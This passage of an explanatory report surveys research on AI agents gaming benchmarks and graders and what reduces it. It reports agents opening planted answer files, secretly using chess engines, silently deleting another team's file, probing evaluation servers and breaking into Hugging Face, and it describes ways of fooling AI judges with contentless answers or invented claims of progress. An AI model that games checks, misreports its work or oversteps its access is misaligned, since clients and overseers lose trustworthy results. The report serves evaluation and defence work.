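| Phan and colleagues | Mostly, opening planted answers | 11.2–77.9%, average over categories |
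| BaitBench | Using a flaw planted in the data | 57.1% of runs |
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8–62.8% |

The definitions in the table cover very different behaviour. Phan and colleagues usually count an agent as cheating once it reads the first few lines of an answer file, even if it discards what it found and admits looking. Gray Swan's definition includes harm to other people's work. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished the job without reporting the deletion. Most clients would object more to that than to a glance at a colleague's file.

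Even on the same benchmark, measured cheating rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in about 0.3 percent of all logs (CAISI) and 3.4 percent of successful ones (a study called Meerkat). Kouremetis and colleagues attribute their much higher figures partly to counting failed attempts and more kinds of behaviour. They also ran the models without the rules against cheating that other evaluations often include.

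It matters a great deal whether anyone has forbidden the shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents a web search tool and, in the first condition, no rule against looking up solutions, but still counted doing so as cheating. Someone who only wanted the puzzle solved might call it research. (Whether an agent does wrong by taking a shortcut that nobody forbade depends on how one reads the brief.) Three models appear in both this study and AISI's, which allows a rough comparison:

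| | No instruction (Kouremetis) | AISI's rules | Sternest instruction (Kouremetis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 14.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 9.1% | 4.3% |

The tasks differ, and each of Kouremetis and colleagues' figures is based on only 23 tasks. Still, AISI's rate falls between the other two for all three models, as we would expect if the rules explained much of the gap.

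Agents also cheat more often on harder tasks, especially when honest work can't succeed. CheatBench is designed to make success look possible, but several of its checkers reject all honest work. The protein checker accepts only the planted sequences. The jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts a planted number unrelated to the picture. Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected before it looked for its colleague's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file in its next step. CheatBench therefore mostly measures what agents do after repeated failure, and clients shouldn't expect the same rates on jobs their agents can do.

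Phan and colleagues also found that a single sentence can make a task seem hopeless. The instructions in another group's chess test said the aim was to measure whether the agent could beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do through its own play. GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess program in 90 percent of 20 games, and Fable 5.1 in 30 percent. When the researchers changed the stated aim to measuring chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15 percent for Astra and zero for Fable.

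Agents sometimes cheat even on tasks they can do. Without an instruction not to cheat, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 hacking puzzles but cheated on 11 of those. When Kouremetis and colleagues told it not to cheat, it passed 20 and cheated on none of them. It had apparently looked up solutions earlier because that was easier than solving the puzzles.

Results also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop. Phan and colleagues tested six models both in their makers' own harnesses and in a general one. The average rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. A business that runs a model in its own software may therefore see rates quite different from the published ones.

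The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In an experiment described by NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, and the more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that cheating depends on the details of training as well as on capability.

Phan and colleagues write that earlier models cheat less because they find fewer planted clues and act on fewer of those they find. The difference looks small for GPT-5. Their figures for all examples imply an average cheating rate of about 56 percent for GPT-5 and 61 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the four tasks they compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of about 14 percent supports the claim much better.

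### How easy the scorers are to fool

While the studies above measure what agents do when they find a weakness, the BenchJack project at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to find out how many weaknesses there are. The researchers built an automated system to attack benchmarks and used it on 13 widely used ones, including GAIA, WebArena, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. They confirmed 45 exploits, each with a working demonstration that gets an inflated or perfect score without doing the task. They rated all 13 benchmarks as critical risks.

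They also collected 50 known faults in three coding benchmarks. Their detection system found all 50, but only after repeated improvement, so this result doesn't show how many unknown faults it would miss.

These results show that scorers can be fooled, but not how often agents fool them in ordinary work. A system built to attack a benchmark will look for flaws that an agent doing a normal job may never find, and a benchmark with a serious flaw can still rank agents correctly if none of them exploits it. Developers who train on such tasks have more reason to worry, because a model makes a huge number of attempts during training, and the table of training rounds shows how little it takes for a rare shortcut to spread. The owner of the wholesale business should assume that his own script is at least as easy to fool as a benchmark that specialists wrote and thousands of people have used.

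### What reduces cheating

The most dependable measure is to *harden the environment*, or remove opportunities to cheat. The evaluator can keep the answers and scoring program on a separate machine, run the checks on a clean copy after the agent has finished, delete the record of later changes to a project and restrict internet access. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening reduced exploits by 87.7 percent. The owner could easily do much of this by keeping his test script and the original ledger in a folder that the agent can't open.

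Hardening has limits, because many jobs need the internet. An agent that can't download last year's exchange rates may not be able to make an honest forecast either. A barrier also has to withstand an agent that tries to get past it. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that the attempt might have succeeded against a less secure system.

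In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Instructions not to cheat are easy to add, but their effect varies. Phan and colleagues added one sentence to the CheatBench tasks, either a reminder to solve the problem independently or "Don't cheat!"

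| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| Reminder to work independently | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, a plain instruction not to look for the answer reduced cheating attempts from 33.0 to 18.6 percent of tasks. A sterner instruction, which listed the forbidden actions, warned that the evaluators were watching and threatened automatic failure, reduced them to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Much of the web searching stopped, and the remaining attempts shifted toward probing the test system for the answer.

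The effect was also erratic. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 30.4 percent of tasks with no instruction, 69.6 percent with the plain instruction and none with the stern one. Kouremetis (2026), in a summary also called *Every Model Cheats*, counts four models in which an instruction increased cheating. Only Gemini 3 Flash had a higher overall rate with an instruction than without one. For the others, the increase may have been in only one kind of cheating, or between the plain and stern versions.

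On BaitBench, the average cheating rate stayed above 50 percent even when the instructions explicitly told agents not to cheat, probably because such an instruction works only if the agent recognises the shortcut as cheating. Opening another candidate's answer is obviously cheating, but exploiting a pattern in the data looks much like ordinary machine learning. A client will probably do better by naming the specific shortcuts he objects to. For instance, the owner could write that the method must not use any sales figures from the months on which he will test it. Mazeika adds that current models follow instructions almost too closely, so an imprecise prohibition can have side effects.

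Suspecting a test of their honesty doesn't seem to deter agents from cheating much. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the episodes where they said they suspected such a test, and in 62.3 percent of the others. This difference doesn't show that suspicion makes agents cheat, because an agent has to find the planted opportunity to cheat before it can either become suspicious of it or use it.

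Hidden tests are of limited use for detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat by storing the expected answers in their code or editing the test file. It compared hidden tests, an AI judge and a program that detects changes to the test file. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. One reason may be that a failed hidden test looks the same whether the agent cheated or made an honest mistake.

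A client often doesn't need to know whether the agent cheated or made an honest mistake. If the owner's script tests the growth formula on numbers the agent hasn't seen, a formula that always returns 10 percent will fail, and the owner can refuse the workbook without proving bad faith. The distinction matters more to a developer, who wants to avoid rewarding cheating, or to a client deciding whether to hire the same agent again.

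A copied solution also passes every hidden test, so someone has to check the agent's log to catch copying. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched for suspicious commands. A person settled the remaining disagreements.

The best long-term remedy would be to train models that don't cheat, and there are signs of progress. With sycophancy excluded, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8 percent on CheatBench, and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 percent. Opus 5.5 also did well on a different set of scenarios from Gray Swan, so the improvement is less likely to be specific to one test. But Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities to cheat that they planted, and AISI notes that developers have known about the problem for more than a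 year without eliminating it.

### What cheating does to a measurement

Cheating makes it harder to tell what an agent can do. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the average pass rate without an instruction was 41.5 percent, but the models passed only 26.1 percent of the tasks without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but cheated on eight of them, so its score was five times what it would have been if only clean passes counted. The researchers therefore want evaluators to report the share of clean passes, which they call the solve rate.

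The solve rate can be misleading in the other direction, because it counts every cheated pass as a failure. Among the 21 models with valid results in all three conditions, clean passes rose from about 27 percent of tasks without an instruction to about 36 percent with either instruction. That increase equals more than half of the passes these models obtained by cheating when they had no instruction. They could apparently have solved many of those tasks honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

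METR faced this problem on a larger scale when it estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and none of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Counting cheated runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the work, while counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but discards the tasks on which the model cheated, which may well be the hardest ones. Finding out whether the model could have done the work requires closing the shortcut and running the task again.

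## What happens when the brief can be read in more than one way?

A client can only rule out the shortcuts he has thought of. Economists use the term *complete contingent contract* for an agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people almost never manage to write one. They can't foresee every situation, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. Some terms are also useless because no court could verify whether the agent had kept them. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at 200 dollars is incomplete, since it doesn't excuse the seller if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas arrive rotten.

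Such contracts work because people interpret them using shared norms. Suppose a worker earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

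Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote this before chatbots were common. Today's agents have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can usually say that breaking the vase would be wrong. But METR's findings on reward hacking show that an agent may know a norm and still break it.

### One workbook, three explanations

The owner's brief requires the forecasting method to come within 5 percent of actual sales on past months. Suppose he tests it on last year's figures for March to June, when March included a large one-off order. One agent builds its method from those same four months, so its forecast nearly repeats them. Another forecasts the previous year's average, 100 a month. The sales figures are invented and in thousands of dollars.

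| | March | April | May | June | Average error, test months | Average error, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the test months | 130 | 96 | 104 | 98 | | |
| Sales a year later | 102 | 106 | 96 | 105 | | |
| Fitted forecast | 128 | 97 | 103 | 99 | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| Flat forecast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8.3% | 4.1% |

The fitted forecast passes the test easily, so the owner follows his brief and accepts it. It then misses by more than twice the limit. The flat forecast would have served him well, but it fails the test, mainly because of the one-off order.

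The agent may have handed in the fitted forecast because of an *honest misreading*. Nothing in the brief requires setting months aside for testing, and statisticians do report how well a method fits the data they built it from. Or the agent may have chosen a *convenient reading* because the wording allowed an easier test, even though it saw that the owner probably wanted one on months not used to build the forecast. If the brief had prohibited using those months and the agent used them anyway, that would be plain cheating.

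The workbook could be identical in all three cases. The agent's log may show whether it considered both readings. Its record on other jobs may also help, because honest misreadings should sometimes create extra work for the agent. If its reading of each of ten unclear points were as random as a coin toss, the chance that all ten would save it work would be 1 in 1,024. However, the reading that takes less work is often the more natural one, so a one-sided record is a reason for suspicion but not proof. If the agent reports which months it used, the owner can correct the mistake, whatever the agent's motive.

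### The shortcut that nobody forbade

Suppose the agent finds a forecast on the owner's shared drive that an accountant made last autumn. It updates the figures and hands in the result. The brief said nothing about earlier forecasts. (The planted answers in CheatBench raise a similar question.)

In the agent's defence, the owner asked for a forecast and got one, and good workers don't start from scratch when useful material is available. He could also have ruled this out in one sentence. That argument has some support in American contract law. Under section 206 of the Restatement, when a term has several reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that works against the party who wrote it.

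On the other hand, the worker who breaks the vase can't excuse herself by saying that nobody mentioned it. No client can list every shortcut, and the agent usually sees a shortcut before the client does. If silence always meant permission, clients would have to write much longer briefs, and delegating would save them less time.

A general rule is unlikely to settle such cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. It may be wrong again if those patients hold the vase sacred and believe breaking it will hurt their recovery.

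It seems best to ask what the client wants the work for. If the owner just needs a forecast for the bank, the accountant's version is a sensible starting point. If he wants a second opinion on the accountant, or is trying out the agent before giving it a bigger job, copying defeats the purpose. The agent often can't tell which, so it should ask, or at least say what it did. Telling him afterwards is enough only if he can undo the result, as he could by refusing a copied forecast but couldn't with the broken vase.

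### Vague briefs also help dishonest clients

The owner can receive a sound workbook, claim that he naturally expected a breakdown by region, and refuse to pay until the agent adds one. Suppose the agent has already spent 300 dollars on the job and the breakdown would cost another 400. The agent collects 600 dollars if it spends the additional 400 and nothing if it refuses, so it gives in, even though it loses 100 dollars overall and would never have agreed to those terms at the start. Economists call this *hold-up*, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it as a risk whenever the parties have to renegotiate an incomplete contract.

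The owner could also call the assumptions unconvincing, reject the work and use his copy anyway. This costs him nothing if he is also the evaluator and a rejection returns the client's money, as it does under ERC-8183. The reasonable-client standard gives the agent some protection, but a dispute panel has only the same vague brief to work from.

Agents may also have a reason to keep a brief vague. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party to a contract may not mention a gap because doing so would reveal something to its disadvantage. An agent that asks which months to hold out for testing loses the chance to choose the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy.

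### Do agents notice gaps and ask?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out details such as error messages. Some agents could question a second model, which had the full description and played the user. When their instructions required them to ask questions, agents solved up to 74 percent more problems than they did from the short descriptions alone. Claude Sonnet 4 regained 89 percent of the success rate it had with full descriptions, but Llama 3.1 70B regained only 54 percent.

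Without instructions about asking questions, agents almost never asked any. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 that it could ask if anything was unclear, it asked no questions for 44 percent of the short descriptions. That fell to 18 percent when they told it questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction. When encouraged to ask, Llama did so for more than 90 percent of the full descriptions, which didn't need questions.

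Two newer benchmarks give success rates with and without clarification. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 software and database tasks. In each task, annotators removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent may ask a simulated colleague for help, but the colleague answers only questions that target one of these flaws. The score is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three attempts.

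*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real commission. Its 100 tasks are based on Upwork jobs that each paid at least 4,000 dollars. The agent has to question a simulated client, then build the software without further contact and pass every acceptance test.

| Benchmark and model | Incomplete brief, no questions | Incomplete brief, with questions | Full brief |
|---|---|---|---|
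| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| HiL-Bench databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 38% | 91% |
| HiL-Bench databases, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5% or less | 5% | 87% |
| HiL-Bench software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 12% | 69% |

Elfeki and colleagues used the 5 percent limit in the HiL-Bench rows as a condition for selecting tasks. In SWE-Clar, asking questions closed 62 percent of the gap between Luna's scores with the incomplete and the full brief, and 51 percent of the gap for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score with questions, 67 percent.

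Asking questions helps agents much less in HiL-Bench than in SWE-Clar, partly because HiL-Bench uses older models and partly because SWE-Clar sets aside time for questions and tells agents what kinds of detail to ask about. Many gaps in HiL-Bench also become apparent only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the brief.

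The scoring is also strict, because the agent has to resolve every gap in a task. An agent with a 62 percent chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four only 15 percent of the time. Its chance of doing so at least once in three independent attempts is 38 percent, which is also Opus 4.6's score on the database tasks. The match is partly luck, since attempts at the same task aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an agent can notice most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks.

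The harness makes a large difference. On Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, which uses one general harness for all models, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first with 27.7 percent. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code with default settings, and it solved only 3 percent. They say some commercial harnesses strongly discourage questions once the agent has started writing code. Stronger instructions to ask questions raised OpenAI's Codex from 7 to 53 percent but Claude Code only to 15, so a client can't assume an instruction that works with one agent will work with another.

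Other studies suggest that agents seldom ask and that asking doesn't prevent every kind of harm. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents asked for clarification at a mean rate of 8.5 to 10.7 percent in every harness but one. The study estimates that clarification would mainly help agents finish the job and would do little to keep them from breaking constraints. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for running computer systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and cues about how much damage an action could do had little effect.

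The simulated clients in SWE-Clar, HiL-Bench and Ambig-SWE are honest and always available. A real client may be busy, not know the answer or change their mind, so these experiments probably overstate how much asking questions helps.

### Making the brief formal

The owner could try to remove the ambiguity by turning his 5 percent limit into a script, but someone has to choose the formula. If the script averages the monthly errors, the fitted forecast is 11.7 percent out a year later and fails. If it compares totals for the four months, the same forecast passes at only 4.4 percent out (427 against 409), because the shortfalls in April and June offset part of the excess in March and May. Whoever writes the script may make this choice without noticing, and the owner sees only the word "passed". In the same way, a test writer can end up requiring details that are missing from the brief.

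Mathematical statements have this problem too, because someone has to translate them into Lean before Lean can check a proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. A correct translation is that there is a point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every point *y*. If the order of *x* and *y* is reversed, the statement becomes that for every *y* there is an *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y*. Lean accepts both as well-formed and would accept a proof of either.

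Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations into Lean go wrong. They had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks, and Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 of those, and a majority of three human reviewers confirmed 54 as mistranslations, or 27 percent of the 198. An expert also reviewed 70 translations that the judges had accepted and disagreed with the judges on three, which suggests that the full rate was about 30 percent.

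Lean's error messages helped the agent write translations that Lean accepted, but not always faithful ones. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can change the meaning. When the agent had no other tools, access to these messages raised the number of translations Lean accepted from 54 to 203, but 67 of the 149 extra translations didn't satisfy the judges.

Zhang and colleagues tested translations without asking for proofs, so the 27 percent figure is not the share of Lean proofs that prove the wrong thing. Some mistranslations are false, so an attempt to prove them would fail. For example, according to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of any matrix that doesn't have one as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets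 the conditions in the translation but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false. Mistranslations that are true but weaker than the original are the dangerous ones, because they can receive a valid proof.

Newer models seem to make far fewer errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same statements, an AI judge rejected 54 of their translations. Further review by AI systems found real errors in only four of those. But nobody checked the translations the judge accepted, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

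A translation can correct the work being checked. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found unfaithful translations of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 out of 117 incorrect ones. One common cause was that the system fixed a small slip, such as a missing transpose, that had made Lean reject the step. Checking the corrected step doesn't show whether the student's own step was right.

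A statement's meaning may depend on definitions elsewhere in the text, so comparing the statement with its translation isn't always enough to find such errors. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes translations that are faithful in one context and unfaithful in another. The client therefore has to check the definitions as well as the statement.

### Questions, examples and priorities

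The approach with the best evidence is to ask questions before work starts. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per problem, while Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and needed about six to get similar information. The client must also be able to answer the questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask about details that affect success and that users are likely to know. Agents did as well with its questions as with GPT-5's, though it asked an average of 3.0 and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The owner can say whether last March's order will recur but may not know which error formula to use.

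One round of questions may not be enough, since some gaps appear only during the work. The agent may also misunderstand the answers. In SWE-Clar, agents misstated 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. Their code passed the tests for 86 to 91 percent of the requirements they could explain correctly, compared with 34 to 68 percent of those they got wrong. The owner could therefore ask the agent, before it starts, to describe exactly how it will test the forecast. He will have found the problem if the agent says it will build the method from the test months.

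Worked examples can settle points that nobody would think to write down. The owner could supply an earlier forecast he was happy with, and the fitted forecast with a note explaining why he would refuse it. The second example rules out the convenient reading. But an agent may not know which features of an example matter, and could copy the layout while missing how the accountant kept the test months separate. The clarification experiments didn't test examples, so the value of examples is plausible but unmeasured.

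An agreed order of priority helps when requirements conflict, as they did in 22 percent of the gaps in HiL-Bench, though it can't supply a missing fact. The owner might want every assumption explained in a two-page report, which may be impossible. He could say that keeping the test months separate comes first, followed by matching the ledger, explaining the assumptions and keeping the report short. Following that order strictly can produce a ten-page report that explains trivial assumptions, so he should also set a limit of perhaps three pages.

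For the most important constraints, enforcing them through the environment is safer than relying on the agent's reading of the brief, since an agent can't build its method from months of data it has never seen. For everything else, both sides should keep a dated record of questions and answers and treat it as part of the brief. The agent then can't claim to have misunderstood a point the owner had settled, and if the owner asks for a regional breakdown after delivery, the record will show that it is a new job.

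## Can another AI system do the judging?

Even with a clear brief, someone has to compare the work with it, and that can take longer than doing the job. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of people's comments on AI-written critiques, cites an estimate that people need about two hours to annotate an agent's run on a SWE-bench task that would take an experienced programmer about one hour. An *AI judge*, a language model that grades another system's work, is much faster and cheaper than a person.

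### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

In the simplest version, a program gives a language model the brief, the deliverable and instructions for judging. The instructions often include a rubric, and the judge scores the deliverable on each criterion. The judge may also receive the agent's log or its account of the work. It then writes its reasons and a verdict, which may be a pass or fail on each criterion, an overall score, or a choice between two deliverables.

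Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a more elaborate judge, which Google DeepMind built to grade 200 professional tasks. The judge is an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It works on an isolated computer that holds the deliverable and final message from the agent being graded, but not the files that agent started from. It can view pages as images to check layout, and run code to read the formulas behind a spreadsheet's numbers. For each criterion, it returns a pass or fail, a reason and the files it relied on.

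Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the deliverable passes. Suppose the owner of the wholesale business gave a weight of 5 to matching the ledger, 4 to keeping the test months separate and 1 to the page limit. A workbook that failed only the page limit would score 90 percent, and one that failed only the ledger criterion would score 50 percent.

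An AI judge's verdict is neither the client's opinion nor an objective check. The judge can apply the same instructions to a thousand workbooks, but *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, warns that AI judges are nondeterministic, so the same work can get a different verdict on a second run. More seriously, what the agent writes about its work can change the verdict, because the judge is a language model that reads this text and may treat it as true.

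### How often AI judges agree with experts

AI judges do best when they have little to work out for themselves. In the MKA study, three experts independently graded one deliverable from each of 50 tasks. They agreed with one another on 99.8 percent of verdicts and with the AI judge on 96.2 percent. Singh and colleagues included only the more important criteria in this comparison.

The judge does well largely because of the rubrics. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing the rubric, which has 71 criteria on average. Each criterion states the correct value or property, so the judge only has to check whether the deliverable has it. The owner couldn't write such a rubric for his forecast without making the forecast first.

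A disagreement rate of 3.8 percent per criterion makes little difference to an average score, but it matters if the work has to meet every criterion. If there are 20 essential criteria and disagreements are independent, the judge and an expert would differ on at least one criterion in 54 percent of deliverables.

*ShellBench* also uses narrow criteria, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. People graded a sample of the same decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 250 of the 278 decisions where they reached a consensus, or 89.9 percent. People confirmed 94 percent of the judge's passes but only 80 percent of its fails, and on safety criteria they confirmed 10 of 17 fails. A client using this judge would be wise to check the work it failed before sending it back.

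Judges have a harder job when they must decide from an agent's log whether it completed the whole task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI judges on 1,302 runs by web agents and compared their verdicts with those of experts. Even the most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, was wrong about roughly 30 percent of the runs it passed. The fixed rules used by the original benchmarks were wrong about roughly 16 percent of the runs they passed, but they recognised only 55.9 percent of the successful runs, compared with the judge's 83.1 percent.

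Later judges seem better, though the tasks and measures differ. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 931 runs by agents that operate smartphones, and the best judge gave the right verdict on 90.9 percent. The graduate students who supplied the correct verdicts agreed with one another 88.4 percent of the time before discussing their differences, so some runs were hard for people too.

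That judge was also one of the simplest, as it saw only the task, the agent's actions and a sample of screenshots. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise finds uneven gains from letting judges gather evidence with tools. Even a good accuracy figure doesn't show which way a judge errs. In the smartphone study, the judge tended to reject successful runs with one underlying model and to accept failed ones with another.

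A rubric that works for people may not work for an AI judge. *Trace2Eval* (2026) gave an AI judge the rubric that human graders had used, and its scores didn't match theirs well enough. The judge reached human-level agreement on several aspects of quality, but not all, after repeated rewrites of its instructions. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, finds that a rubric written for the particular task improves automatic graders' agreement with people more than anything else does. But AI judges were better at reproducing lawyers' ranking of answers at three quality levels when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored each one against a rubric.

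Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a judge will notice a particular mistake. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judges on reports and logs from AI research agents, pairing each original with a copy that differed only in one planted error. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy. No judge succeeded more than 55 percent of the time on any of the three kinds of error.

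| Judge | Errors in reasoning | Errors in using tools | Errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |

These figures are less bad than they look, because ties count as failures. A judge that gives both versions 8 out of 10 gets no credit, so random guessing wouldn't score 50 percent. But a tie is still a problem for a client who relies on the score. The owner's judge might give the report 8 out of 10 whether or not the forecast treats last March's one-off order as regular demand. Newer models may do better. The researchers also found that judging a report piece by piece caught more errors than judging it as a whole.

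### How AI judges are fooled

The failures above occur without anyone trying to cause them, but judges also make errors that an agent can exploit. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues fooled a judge of the time with a "null model" that gave the same answer to every question. The answer addressed none of the questions and was written to manipulate the judge. The null model won 86.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model.

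Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that some judges accept nearly empty answers. They tried ten responses, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. The judges had the question and the correct answer, and only had to say whether the response matched. The table gives the share of these responses that judges accepted on one of five sets of questions.

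| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The paper's abstract correctly lists o1 and Claude 4 among the affected models, but they were far harder to fool than the open models. Having a judge reason first, or taking the majority of several verdicts, didn't reliably help, but training did. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 contentless answers, marked as wrong, to a judge's training data. The resulting judge accepted almost none of the ten responses, and its verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's.

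Empty answers are easy to test for, but a false account of real work is harder to deal with. In one example from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent looking for a hotel package picks 31 March as the arrival date instead of 30 March. The judge notices the error and fails the run. When the agent's written reasoning includes a claim that it selected the right date, the judge passes the same run, although the log still shows the wrong date.

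The researchers repeated this on 800 runs by web agents. Another model rewrote the agents' reasoning, while every action and screenshot stayed the same. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 27 points, which the paper's figures imply was from about 29 to 56 percent. A confident tone without false claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Newer judges resisted better, but even o4-mini's false acceptance rate rose by 7.5 points under one kind of rewriting, which more than doubled it. (The "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract seems to be a relative increase of this kind, not a false acceptance rate.)

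Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 18, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 7.5 to 3. But the defences that worked best also lowered the share of genuine successes that judges recognised by 10 to 20 points. Hiding the reasoning prevents it from misleading the judge, but for one judge that share fell by 13 points, since the reasoning also helps a judge understand what the agent was doing. The researchers conclude that these defences mainly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

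The nine judges in this study are now dated, and the agents didn't write the misleading reasoning themselves, so the study shows that the weakness exists but not how often agents exploit it. But the legal review, from October 2026, concludes that no rubric-based judge is yet robust to manipulation.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses how such influence affects an agent's incentives, and argues that the agent's report may inform the client's decision but shouldn't affect the verdict that determines the agent's pay. Suppose an agent normally earns more by reporting honestly than by misreporting. If the verdict can change the payment by *L* dollars, and the agent's wording can shift the probability of a verdict by at most ε, the advantage of honesty can shrink by up to 2*L*ε. Half of this comes from influencing the verdict directly, and half from reporting what a biased judge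 favours.

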